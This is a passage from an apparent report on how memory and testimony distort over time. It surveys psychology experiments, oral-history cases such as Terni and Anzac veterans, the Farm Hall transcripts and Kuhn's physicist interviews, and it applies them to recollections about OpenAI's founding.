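One of the stories was a murder mystery. Somebody has killed Ellington Breese with toxic gas, and the suspects are his nephew, Walters, and his secretary, Boardman. The story contained seven incriminating facts and three exonerating ones about each man. After reading it, 37 students each wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against a suspect the researchers had chosen. Another 25 wrote down what they could remember about one suspect. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

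The students who had played prosecutor remembered a larger share of the incriminating facts about the man they had accused than about the other suspect. Their mistakes also tended to incriminate him, because they attributed clues about the other suspect to him and remembered harmless facts as suspicious. The students who had written neutral accounts showed no such bias.

Tversky and Marsh concluded that the speech also gave students a general picture of a guilty man, which they used to rebuild the story. Going over the damaging facts and neglecting the rest doesn't seem enough to explain the bias, because the neutral accounts contained just as many damaging facts as the speeches did. In another experiment, students complained about a fictional roommate in general terms, without citing particular incidents, and their memories of what the roommate had done still became biased.

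The effects were modest. In the first experiment, 50 students wrote a letter either complaining about one of two roommates or recommending him or her to a fraternity or sorority. Of the facts that suited their letter, they later recalled an average of 4.46 about the roommate they had discussed and 3.87 about the other, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Letters of complaint had a stronger effect than letters of recommendation. The students had no stake in the outcome, wrote for at most ten minutes and took the memory test within the same hour. Nobody has run the experiment on people who argue one side of a real dispute for two years, as the parties in *Musk v. Altman* did, but that would probably have at least as much effect as a single practice speech.

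Telling a story to amuse people seems to do less harm. In *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight*, Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky (2004) had 63 students read a comic story about a bartender's hectic night. A third were asked to retell it entertainingly and a third to retell it accurately, in both cases three times over four days. The rest didn't retell it. At the end, all the students tried to write down exactly what had happened in the story.

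| How students had told the story | Share of events recalled at the end | Invented events in the final account, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 58% | 3.2 |
| To entertain | 50% | 3.5 |
| Not at all | 47% | 3.6 |

The entertainers' last performance contained an average of 12.6 invented events, compared with 3.4 for the students who were trying to be accurate. Most of these inventions disappeared when the researchers asked for the facts. The entertainers did not get the benefit of careful rehearsal, but they remembered the story no worse than people who had not retold it. Four days is a short time, though, and someone who tells the funny version for ten years may find it harder to return to the facts.

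In the study by Dudukovic and colleagues, students trying to be accurate also said "um" and "uh" more than twice as often as students trying to entertain. Among the entertainers, the most fluent got the highest marks for entertainment. A smooth anecdote on a podcast may simply be well practised.

An interviewer is an audience too, and people often adjust their answers to the interviewer's age, race, gender and status, and try to say what they think the interviewer wants to hear (Ritchie 2011, *The Oxford Handbook of Oral History*). The first oral history archive, at Columbia University, deleted the questions from its early transcripts, so each interview read like a continuous memoir. The oral historian Alessandro Portelli objected in *The Peculiarities of Oral History* (1981) that this makes it look as if the speaker would say the same things to anybody. For the same reason, anyone quoting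 a founder's podcast interview should check what the host had just asked.

### How details pass between witnesses

*Memory conformity* means adopting details from another person's account and later remembering them as one's own. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, studied it by showing the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime. Each video contained some details that the other did not, but both people believed they had watched the same one. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen and others did not. Afterwards, everyone took a memory test alone.

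Of the people who had talked with a partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have got from that partner. Those aged 60 to 80 were no more likely to do this than those aged 18 to 30. Some may have known where the detail came from and included it because they trusted their partner. Others may have come to believe they had seen it themselves. A reader of their statements couldn't tell which had happened, and after a few years the people themselves perhaps couldn't either.

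The borrowed details were true, since the partner had seen them. That makes memory conformity hard to detect, because a witness may be right about something they didn't see. If two people have talked about a meeting since it happened, their matching accounts may come from only one person's memory. Participants in the early history of AI safety often worked together for years afterwards, and many have read the same books about that period.

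Listeners can lose details as well. When people practise recalling some parts of an event, they find it harder to recall related parts that they did not practise, which psychologists call *retrieval-induced forgetting*. *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Hirst and Koppel, 2007) tested whether this also happens to people who only listen. Pairs of people studied the same material, and then one of them recalled part of it aloud. Later both had more trouble remembering related things that the speaker had left out. The effect appeared with word pairs, with stories, and in free conversation. *Building consensus about the past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2010) found it again with a different story and in another set of conversations.

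Listeners seem to forget what a speaker leaves out because they silently remember along with the speaker. People who paid attention only to how smoothly the speaker talked didn't show the effect. It also occurs with strong personal memories. In *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation*, pairs of people talked about how they had experienced the attacks of September 11, and both speakers and listeners showed signs of forgetting what the conversation had skipped. The evidence was how long they took to answer questions, so those memories had become harder to reach but had not necessarily disappeared.

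If one founder always tells the story of a company's origins the same way, colleagues who hear it may gradually stop thinking of the parts he leaves out. They would then agree with him because they had kept hearing his version, whether or not it was right. An early interview with someone who left the group and stopped hearing the story may therefore be especially valuable.

### What rehearsal preserves

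Retelling also preserves memories that would otherwise fade. Alice Hoffman, an oral historian, tested this on her husband Howard, an experimental psychologist who had served in a mortar unit in the Second World War. She recorded his memories of the war in 1978 and again in 1982, and the couple compared both accounts with military records and other soldiers' memories. They published the results in *Archives of Memory* (1990).

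The two accounts agreed closely, and the other evidence confirmed much of what he described. The Hoffmans concluded that some memories become so fixed that they deserve to be called archival. They thought these memories had lasted because the events had mattered to him and he had gone over them many times since.

This evidence comes from one man, with an unusual interest in memory, talking to his wife. But it fits what Hirst and colleagues found in their much larger group, whose memories also changed little after the first few years. Howard Hoffman gave his first interview 33 years after the war ended. His story had probably stopped changing long before then, so only the military records, and not a comparison with the version he gave four years later, could reveal what had changed in the 1940s.

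People can repeat the same wrong story for years. One participant in the study by Hirst and colleagues first reported making breakfast, but in 2004 remembered ironing in a dorm room and gave the same answer seven years later. If the study had begun in 2004, the researchers would have had no reason to suspect that the answer had ever been different. Similarly, ten matching interviews about Musk's quarrel with Page would show only that the story had stopped changing by the first interview. When accounts differ over the years, the earliest is usually the best guide, although it too may date from after the story stopped changing.

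A story can also change for reasons other than invention. Portelli notes that nobody gives the same testimony twice, and recommends interviewing people more than once because they say different things as they come to trust the interviewer. A witness who adds a detail in a third interview may have borrowed it from someone else, or may not have been asked about it before.

### Luigi Trastulli and the wrong year

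Many oral historians think some errors are worth studying for their own sake, whereas this report has so far treated errors as something to find and remove. The best-known example involves a death in the Italian steel town of Terni.

On 17 March 1949, police in Terni killed a young steelworker named Luigi Trastulli during a demonstration against Italy's decision to join NATO. In 1953, the steelworks laid off a large part of its workforce, and workers fought the police in the streets. When Portelli interviewed workers in Terni in the 1970s, more than half of those who told the story said that Trastulli had died in 1953, during the street fighting over the layoffs.

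Portelli had no doubt that the killing took place in 1949, but he was interested in why so many people had made the same mistake about the date. He argued that Terni's workers remembered the postwar years as one long struggle, and that Trastulli had come to stand for all of it. In a later essay, *The Death of Luigi Trastulli*, he added that the workers had felt humiliated because they had been unable to respond to the killing when it happened. Moving the death to 1953 made it part of a fight in which they had hit back. That fight was also over their jobs, which meant more to many of them than a treaty.

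A second case from Terni involved an old Communist leader who was ill when Portelli recorded him. After the war, the Italian Communist Party had cooperated with its former opponents instead of trying to start a revolution. The old man said he had once come close to overturning that policy. He had never played any such part, and Portelli concluded that he was recounting a daydream. Portelli then heard much the same story from someone elsewhere in the country. He took this as a sign of how many party members had secretly wished for a revolution, a wish the party's official memoirs were unlikely to mention.

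### Composure

Oral historians use the word *composure* for the way people shape their life stories. People compose a story from the words and images their society provides, and they do so to feel composed, or at ease with the life they have had. They also need listeners who will accept the story.

Alistair Thomson, an Australian historian, developed the idea in *Anzac Memories* (1994), which was based on interviews from the 1980s with working-class veterans of the First World War. Australians had grown up with a legend of these men, the Anzacs, as brave, resourceful and cheerful soldiers. A veteran who had been terrified had trouble fitting himself into that legend.

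One of them, Fred Farrall, had fought on the Western Front and come home with his nerves badly damaged. He felt he had fallen short as a soldier, and for years he hardly spoke about the war. He later became active in the labour movement, where he found a different story, about a naive young man whom the powerful had sent to fight for their interests. By the 1980s, books and films had made Australians more willing to see the soldiers as victims as well as heroes. Farrall could now talk about his fear to people who respected him for it.

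Farrall need not have got any facts wrong at any stage, but the parts of his experience he could talk about changed, and so did his view of what they meant. Composure can therefore affect a story that passes every check against the documents. Portelli noticed something similar in Terni, where several people avoided describing acts close to sabotage. He thought they remembered these acts clearly but no longer considered them acceptable, because their own politics or their party's had changed.

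Some of Thomson's veterans went further and described scenes from the 1981 film *Gallipoli* as if they had lived through them. This looks like ordinary source confusion, but composure may help explain why they borrowed from that film. The film gave them a version of the war that their grandchildren already knew and admired.

### Can this reading excuse any error?

The obvious objection to reading errors this way is that the historian can never discredit a witness. Every interview counts as a success, because a true statement is evidence about the event and a false one is evidence about the speaker's deeper feelings. Portelli invites this objection when he writes that there are no "false" oral sources.

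Portelli replies in the next sentence of the same essay that historians must first check an oral account by the same standards they apply to any other document, and only then ask what its errors mean. In the Terni case, without firm evidence that Trastulli died in 1949, nobody could have noticed that the workers had changed the date of his death, or asked why. Their testimony about when he died is wrong. Portelli applies the same standard to written records, and points out that the official police report on the killing opens with a statement that it relies on "verbal information".

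That answers the charge that any error can pass as truth, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular interpretation of an error is correct. Psychologists would expect some people to misdate Trastulli's death anyway, because the street fighting of 1953 was a memorable landmark and both events involved workers and police. They would also expect the mistake to spread in a town where everyone told the story to everyone else. Neither explanation assumes that the workers' honour was wounded. The workers changed the cause of the death as well as its date, and they told Portelli about their shame. Both facts support his reading, but it is still an interpretation, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

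The method also needs many narrators. A historian can learn something about a town from a mistake that half its people share, but one person's mistake may be only a slip. The founding of OpenAI had only a few central witnesses, and most of them had talked to each other, to journalists or to lawyers before they testified. If one of them puts a conversation in the wrong year, a historian should consider whether the witness confused a landmark or borrowed a detail before looking for a hidden meaning.

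## Do people rewrite their past reasons to fit what they believe now?

A person's reasons for a decision are harder to check than dates, which documents can often correct. Nobody else can observe the person's reasoning, and they may never have written it down. By the time an interviewer asks, the person knows how the decision turned out and may have spent years defending it.

Psychologists have found that people revise their memories of what they expected, believed, chose and contributed, often in ways that suit their present views. But many people in the experiments don't do this, and the revisions are usually modest and sometimes have nothing to do with vanity.

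### Four explanations for a changed reason

*Retrospective self-justification* means revising one's past motives or choices, without necessarily noticing, so that they look reasonable or good now. Suppose a researcher emailed a friend in 2016 that she was joining an AI company for the salary. In 2026 she tells an interviewer that she joined because she was worried about safety. At least four things could have happened:

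| Explanation | What has happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | She now believes the more flattering reason. | She gives the same reason in private, where she has nothing to gain, and her other errors also tend to flatter her. |
| Lying | She remembers the salary and hides it. | A recent private message mentions the salary, or asks somebody else not to. |
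| Ordinary forgetting | She has lost the original reason and fills the gap with a likely one. | Her errors about that period go in all directions, and some make her look worse. |
| Honest reinterpretation | She remembers the salary but has come to think that safety mattered more to her than she realized. | She brings up the salary herself and explains why she sees it differently now. |

The 2016 email contradicts the 2026 interview in all four cases, so it can't help a historian tell the cases apart. The historian would need to know what she believed when she gave the interview, and people rarely leave a record of what they privately remember at such times.

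The email could also be the misleading source. Perhaps her friend was cynical about AI safety and she didn't want to sound earnest. Or she may have had both reasons and given each listener one, which is close to what oral historians mean by composure. The explanations can overlap, since someone who has forgotten why she took a job can guess a reason she likes.

### Remembering what one expected

*Hindsight bias* means remembering one's earlier expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they were. Fischhoff and Beyth tested it in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students did not know they would be asked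 about their estimates again.

After the trip, the researchers asked the students to give the same numbers again. Anyone who couldn't remember a number was to give the one they would have chosen before the trip. The students then marked which of the events they thought had happened.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, which is not reliably above chance. Bernstein et al. (2016) give the example of students who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely and later recalled thinking it likely.

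Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance of happening had taken place. Their remembered predictions contained hardly any surprises that large. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget how often events surprised them will not learn to expect surprises.

They suggested that people start from what they know now and try to work back to their earlier state of mind, but don't go back far enough. People can make this mistake without wanting to look clever. The students had no stake in Nixon's diplomacy, and those who had made no predictions beforehand showed much the same bias when asked what they would have predicted.

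The experiment involved only about 120 students, but many other studies have since found the effect. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers that discuss it, with evidence from labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. Someone who now says they knew in 2015 how powerful AI companies would become may sincerely remember a confidence they did not have. The same may be true of critics who say they always knew those companies would abandon their ideals.

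### Remembering one's earlier self

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. The students first rated their own skills. Some then took the course, while others, chosen at random, stayed on a waiting list. About three weeks later, Conway and Ross asked all the students to recall their original ratings and warned them that their answers would be checked.

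Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on the waiting list made no such consistent error. The course did not raise anyone's grades, but its students thought they had improved more, and months later they remembered their grades for that period as better than they were.

Conway and Ross argued that people infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and a theory about how much they have changed. Most people expect a course to help. If it didn't, they can still see an improvement by remembering their starting point as worse than it was.

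People who expect no change make the opposite mistake. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell asked students to write essays against their own opinions. When students felt they had written freely, or had little outside reason to write, their opinions moved towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered correctly.

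People who took part in AI safety's history may overstate or understate how much their views have changed. Someone who says they laughed at the idea of dangerous AI until they read a particular book may exaggerate how dismissive they once were, while someone who says they have always been worried may have missed a real change of mind. The first account is not more trustworthy just because it makes the speaker's younger self look foolish, since it may also make the speaker look wise now.

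### Remembering a choice

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) studied how people remember the options they chose between. In one experiment, 142 Princeton students picked one of two imaginary job candidates, Marisa or Luke. Each had four good features, such as "quite intelligent", and four bad ones, such as "easily discouraged". Five minutes later, the students saw a mixed list of these features and a few new ones, and had to say which candidate each belonged to, if either.

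When people recalled the candidates they had chosen between, their answers favoured the one they had picked. The same happened with blind dates and roommates, mostly because people credited the chosen option with more of the good features. In one version of the roommate experiment, they also credited the person they had chosen with attractive qualities that were in neither description.

Even so, students in the job experiment assigned 82% of the good features they recognized, and 95% of the bad ones, to the correct candidate. The bias towards the chosen option averaged between a fifth and just under half of a standard deviation, depending on the scenario, so the memories of people who chose differently overlapped a great deal.

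In a later paper, *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather separated what people had chosen from what they thought they had chosen. Some participants misremembered their choice without prompting, and others received a false "reminder" that they had picked the option they had rejected. In both cases, their memories favoured the option they now believed they had chosen. A board member who wrongly remembers voting for a merger might therefore recall good arguments for it that he rejected at the time.

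When people can't remember which option had a good feature, they seem to assume it was the one they chose, reasoning that they must have picked the better option. This is often a sensible guess. Mather and colleagues thought the bias could be stronger for important decisions because people want to have chosen well, but that it might be weaker because people remember such decisions in more detail. Their experiments can't settle which effect is larger, since the choices were imaginary and the longest delay was about 45 minutes.

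### Remembering one's generosity and share of the work

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, came closer to testing whether people protect a good opinion of themselves. In five experiments, 3,190 people each made five decisions about how to split money with anonymous strangers. In four of the experiments, they had also said what split they considered fair. The researchers then gave them a surprise memory test, asking what share they had given away on average, and paid them for accurate answers.

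People who had given less than they thought was fair tended to remember giving more than they had. People who had met their own standard made no consistent error, even when that standard was low and they had given little. People who had given more than they thought was fair did not tend to remember giving less. If participants had only been guessing from what they considered fair, this last group should have remembered amounts lower than they gave and closer to what they thought was fair.

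In the final experiment, each person had to copy the decisions of someone from an earlier group. Among those who gave less than they thought fair, people who felt responsible anyway remembered being more generous than they were, while people who said they bore no responsibility showed no bias. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel responsible may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that guilt is involved in the error.

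Some participants may have known the true figure and reported a more flattering one. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely, because the answers were anonymous and inaccurate ones cost participants money. That argument doesn't apply in a courtroom or on a podcast, where speakers are identified and often have something to gain.

Donors and founders also have to remember how much of a shared project was theirs. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked both spouses in 37 married couples to mark on a line how they divided responsibility for each of 20 activities. For 16 of the activities, the spouses' claims added up on average to more than 100%.

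The spouses also claimed too large a share of causing arguments and making the house messy, which wanting credit can't easily explain. Ross and Sicoly preferred the simpler explanation that people remember more of their own efforts because they were there for all of them. The spouses could give more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's. Several founders of the same organisation could therefore each claim most of the work without being dishonest or especially vain.

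### Why "why did you do it?" is the harder question

People can say what they did by recalling an event that others could have seen, but to say why they did it, they have to identify a cause. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, and that when asked, they give a reason that seems plausible.

In a well-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected them, virtually all said no.

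In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the memorized words. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

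Explanations like these can be true and still leave out what made the difference. People can also report an influence that wasn't there. Students read a distressing scene from a novel, some with a passage about a baby's messy crib and some without it. Of those who saw the passage, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, yet those who didn't see it found the scene just as moving. The second group also predicted that the passage would have increased the impact, so the first group could have given the same answer without examining their own reactions.

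Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. They thought people would often be right when the real cause was obvious and plausible.

The main criticism is that these experiments don't test insight into one's own decisions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study confuses the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper may know that she felt the fabric, compared two pairs and settled on one. She doesn't know that the pair's position affected her judgment, but she was unlikely to learn that through introspection.

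There is also direct evidence that people can report how they decide. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. They calculated from these choices how much weight each person gave to attributes like size or traffic noise, then compared the results with what people said about how they chose.

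The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The participants did better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier research underestimated people because it assumed everyone weighed all the attributes in the same way, which only 40% of their participants did.

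These participants were describing choices they had just made, using a list of attributes on a screen. A founder explaining why he started a laboratory has no such list, and he made the decision once, a decade ago. He may have understood his reasons well at the time and forgotten them since. Even at the time, he might have known that he was worried about AI but not how much a rivalry had increased that worry.

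### Farm Hall

Laboratory studies can't follow a justification as it takes shape among people whose reputations depend on it, but a set of recordings from 1945 comes close to doing so. In July of that year, the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. The group included Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, and Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

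On the evening of 6 August, the scientists learned that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Hahn taunted the others, calling them second-raters. After the nine o'clock news removed most of their doubts, they began to argue about why Germany had not built a bomb.

The German scientists gave several explanations for their failure that night. Horst Korsching, one of the younger physicists, said that the Americans could cooperate on a huge scale and the Germans could not. Heisenberg said they would not have had the courage in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. He also said that he had believed in a reactor but never in a bomb, and had been glad of it at heart. Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn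 said he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, another younger member of the project, privately called Weizsäcker's claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone.

Weizsäcker soon had an account for the history books in which the Germans had peacefully developed a uranium engine under Hitler, while the Americans and British had built a horrible weapon. In fact, the Germans had failed to build a working reactor.

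On 8 August the group wrote a statement for the outside world that was more cautious than Weizsäcker had been. They said they had worked on a reactor because a bomb did not seem feasible with the means available in Germany. They did not claim to have refused to build one on moral grounds. Heisenberg took a middle position in a 1947 *Nature* article. He wrote that circumstances had spared the German physicists the decision whether to build a bomb, but also that they had deliberately tried to keep control of the project.

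In a 1959 letter, Max von Laue, a physicist who was at Farm Hall but had not worked on the project, described how his colleagues arrived at their story. He called it a *Lesart*, German for a version or reading, and said it had taken shape in conversations at the table. He named Weizsäcker as the leader, said Heisenberg had mostly kept quiet, and did not remember anyone raising ethical considerations. His letter is also a recollection, written 14 years later, and the transcripts contradict it on that last point, because Weizsäcker's "on principle" was an ethical claim, whatever its merits.

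Some historians read the transcripts more kindly. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg understood how to build a bomb, kept this from the authorities and let the project wither. He could cite word carried to the United States in the spring of 1941 by Fritz Reiche, a refugee physicist, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. The project had not yet failed, so nobody could have invented the message to excuse its failure.

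Powers also drew on the argument about how much uranium a bomb needs. On the night of 6 August, Heisenberg gave Hahn an estimate on the order of a ton, which was far too high. Hahn asked why he had earlier spoken of 50 kilograms. Powers took this to suggest that Heisenberg had known a realistic figure during the war. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated the transcripts in *Hitler's Uranium Club* (1996), concluded instead that Heisenberg had never properly worked out how a bomb functions. Eight days after talking to Hahn, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better calculation, using physics he may have remembered or worked out that week.

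Mark Walker, who has written several studies of the German project, argues that the army decided in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would not affect the war, and that the scientists carried on with their smaller programme. In his account, they never had to decide whether to build a bomb for Hitler, so nobody can know what they would have done. He rejects both secret resistance and simple incompetence as explanations. His account is fairly close to Heisenberg's 1947 version, except that Heisenberg also suggested the physicists had steered events.

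Walker's account fits most of the evidence best, though Reiche's message is hard to dismiss. Whichever account is right, Weizsäcker explained a result with several causes as a collective choice within hours of hearing the news, and his colleagues objected to his face or behind his back. He may have been describing reluctance he had really felt. The recordings show what he said in August 1945, but not what he had wanted in 1942 or whether he believed his own explanation.

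### What Heisenberg and Bohr remembered of 1941

Heisenberg also had to explain his visit to German-occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, when he talked privately with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been his mentor. Neither man is known to have written down at the time what they said about atomic weapons.

Heisenberg described his conversation with Bohr in a 1957 letter to the journalist Robert Jungk, whose book on the atomic scientists had presented the Germans as reluctant to build a bomb. As Heisenberg remembered it, he asked Bohr on an evening walk whether physicists should work on uranium in wartime, given what it might lead to. Bohr asked whether a weapon was really possible. Heisenberg said that it was in principle, but would take an enormous effort that one could only hope would not succeed during the war. He thought Bohr was too shocked to take in the rest. Jungk printed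 part of the letter in a later edition but left out Heisenberg's warning not to take him for a member of the resistance to Hitler.

Bohr read Heisenberg's account and drafted a reply, which he never sent. His family released it in 2002 with ten other documents. In the draft, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg's memory had deceived him, and that he himself remembered "every word". He recalled that they had talked in his room at the institute, and that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. He also recalled Heisenberg saying he had spent two years on little else. Bohr remembered no hint that German physicists were trying to prevent it. If he had seemed shocked, he wrote, it was because he had learned that Germany was racing to build a bomb.

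Bohr's drafts count against Heisenberg's story, because Bohr had less to excuse. But they are also recollections, written at least 16 years after the event, so they are less conclusive than many readers thought. John Dean's testimony is a good reason to doubt anyone who remembers every word. Between 1941 and 1957, Bohr escaped from Denmark, told colleagues about Heisenberg's visit and worked with the Americans who built the bomb. All of this could have led him to remember a vague and frightening conversation as clearer than it was.

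Bohr and Heisenberg both remembered that Heisenberg raised the subject of atomic weapons, that he thought them possible and that Bohr was alarmed. They disagreed about where they were, how Heisenberg put it and what he was trying to achieve. Heisenberg visited Bohr more than once that week, according to a letter he wrote to his wife from Copenhagen, so they may have been remembering different conversations. He did not mention bombs in the letter, but a careful person would have avoided writing about them in a letter sent by post.

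Bohr could contradict Heisenberg's account of what he had said, but not of what he had privately meant. The surviving documents fit two readings. The most charitable is that Heisenberg, who could have been charged with treason, hinted at his doubts so cautiously that Bohr heard only the threat. A less charitable one is that Heisenberg came to Copenhagen sure of a German victory and later remembered the doubts he wished he had expressed.

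### From averages to one named person

The experiments compare groups, and a group's average can show an error even when many of its members remember correctly. In the third experiment by Carlson and colleagues, 143 people gave less than they thought fair, but only 64 of them misremembered the amount, and some of those remembered giving less than they had. Even after several months, about one in six of the students Fischhoff and Beyth tested showed no hindsight bias for events they thought had happened. A historian therefore can't conclude from these group results alone that a particular founder's memory is self-flattering.

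Researchers can also measure how much memory changes when people have nothing to justify. Conway and Ross used people on a waiting list for this comparison, and Carlson and colleagues used people who felt no responsibility. But nobody can compare a chief executive with an identical one who made the same decision and was never sued over it. The nearest substitute is to check many of the same person's statements against documents, including both matters where they had something to gain and matters where they didn't. If the errors are concentrated where the speaker had something to gain, and always favour the speaker, self-justification becomes a more likely explanation, although lying would produce the same pattern.

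The size of the effect in real disputes is unknown. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, weeks or months and concerned small sums, imaginary roommates or other people's diplomacy. Founders have had a decade to revise their memories and much stronger reasons to do so. But they also cared more about the events and have old messages that can remind them of what they thought.

People can also too easily apply a psychological explanation to only one side. Anyone who suspects Altman or Brockman of improving his motives in hindsight has to allow that Musk may have done the same, and that a former colleague who now says she saw the trouble coming may be showing hindsight bias. When an old email gives one reason and a later interview gives another, a historian can report both and say which came first. The historian needs further evidence about the speaker to call the difference self-justification,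 and evidence that the speaker remembered the truth to call it a lie.

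## How can a recollection be checked against documents?

Historians of physics began comparing interviews with old letters and notebooks in the early 1960s, and learned how mostly by trial and error. They found that interviews are poor evidence about where an idea came from and much better evidence about what life was like at the time. Documents can correct many errors of memory, but they have faults of their own, so a historian needs a method for weighing the two.

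### Kuhn's interviews with the quantum physicists

From 1961 to 1964 Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian known for his theory of scientific revolutions, led a project to interview the people who had created quantum physics. It was too late to interview Albert Einstein, who had died in 1955, or Erwin Schrödinger, who died just before the project started. *Gathering the human stories of science* (Good, 2017) recounts that Niels Bohr, who was 77 and weak, answered questions in five short sessions in the autumn of 1962 and died the day after the last one.

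According to *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026), Kuhn and his colleagues recorded more than 200 interviews with 100 people. Kuhn mainly wanted to know how the physicists had arrived at their ideas, and he was disappointed. In 1963 he told his funders that almost nobody could say much about where new ideas came from, what difficulties people had in developing them, or how other physicists received them. Thirty years later he still called the interviewing "frustrating as hell". Most of the physicists were in their seventies or eighties and were trying to remember work from more than forty years earlier.

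Some of them were also sure of things that were wrong. In 1913 Bohr published a model of the atom that explained the Balmer formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Hints in the paper and in Bohr's letters led Kuhn and his collaborator John Heilbron to suspect that Bohr had worked out a detailed model some time before he saw that the formula mattered. When they asked him about it, repeatedly, he called the questions silly and insisted that he could have done no significant work on models without the formula. Documents discovered later showed that he had done such work before he recognized the formula's importance.

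Heilbron and Kuhn wrote in 1969 that such memory errors were typical of their interviews. Scientists often could not recall, or even imagine, having done work that physics later discarded. A few years earlier, in his unsent reply to Heisenberg, Bohr had claimed to remember every word of a conversation from 1941.

The same physicists talked easily about their teachers, their institutes and the people around them. Kuhn had not expected this and often failed to follow it up. In July 1962 he asked James Franck when Franck had first heard of Bohr's model, because many physicists regarded an experiment that Franck and Gustav Hertz published in 1914 as its first confirmation. Franck said he had read Bohr's paper in 1916, when he was a soldier lying paralysed in hospital. He was certain he had not heard of it when he and Hertz wrote their article, but did not know whether he had heard of it in between.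 Kuhn asked again about the model and did not ask how Franck had got hold of a physics paper in a wartime hospital.

This fits the memory experiments, in which people remember the general situation but forget the details of who thought of what. Kuhn had asked mostly about the things people remember worst. Anyone who asks a founder of an AI laboratory where the idea for it came from is asking the same kind of question.

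Other historians of recent science have faced the same problem. Lillian Hoddeson's *The conflict of memories and documents* (2006), a chapter on the practical dilemmas of oral history, is about this problem.

### A story that a whole field tells

Sometimes everyone in a field tells the same story, perhaps because they learned it from the same few people. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined a case in AI history in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996).

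The perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, was an ancestor of today's neural networks. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple machines of this kind could not perform certain tasks. In the standard story, the book showed that the whole approach was hopeless, and researchers gave it up until the 1980s.

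Olazaran interviewed participants in the debate over neural networks and compared their accounts with what researchers had published at the time. The proofs in Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* mostly concerned machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. Rosenblatt and others already knew that such machines had serious limits, and some leading groups had moved to other work before the book came out. A few researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s. Olazaran argued that the story of a decisive proof had helped to justify symbolic AI, the rival approach that Minsky and Papert favoured. Rosenblatt died in 1971, so he could not give later interviewers his version.

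The standard story was right that the book contained the proofs and that the field shrank, but its claim that one caused the other was weak. Participants and textbooks had repeated that claim for years, so asking more people who had learned it from them would not have exposed the problem.

### How to interview a witness

Reading beforehand makes for a better interview. Good, who directed the history centre at the American Institute of Physics, usually allows at least 30 hours to prepare for an interview. He asks for the interviewee's CV and anything autobiographical they have written, and reads all of it along with a good selection of their research papers. Kuhn and Heilbron could tell that Bohr's answers were doubtful only because they had read his letters and his paper closely.

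A well-prepared interviewer also knows which answer to expect and can easily suggest it. Bohr was stubborn enough to resist, but another witness might have agreed that there had probably been an earlier model. The interviewer should therefore first ask for the whole story in the witness's own words and let them finish. Police officers begin the same way when they use the *cognitive interview*, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s. Diamond's unusually accurate participants also chose what to report.

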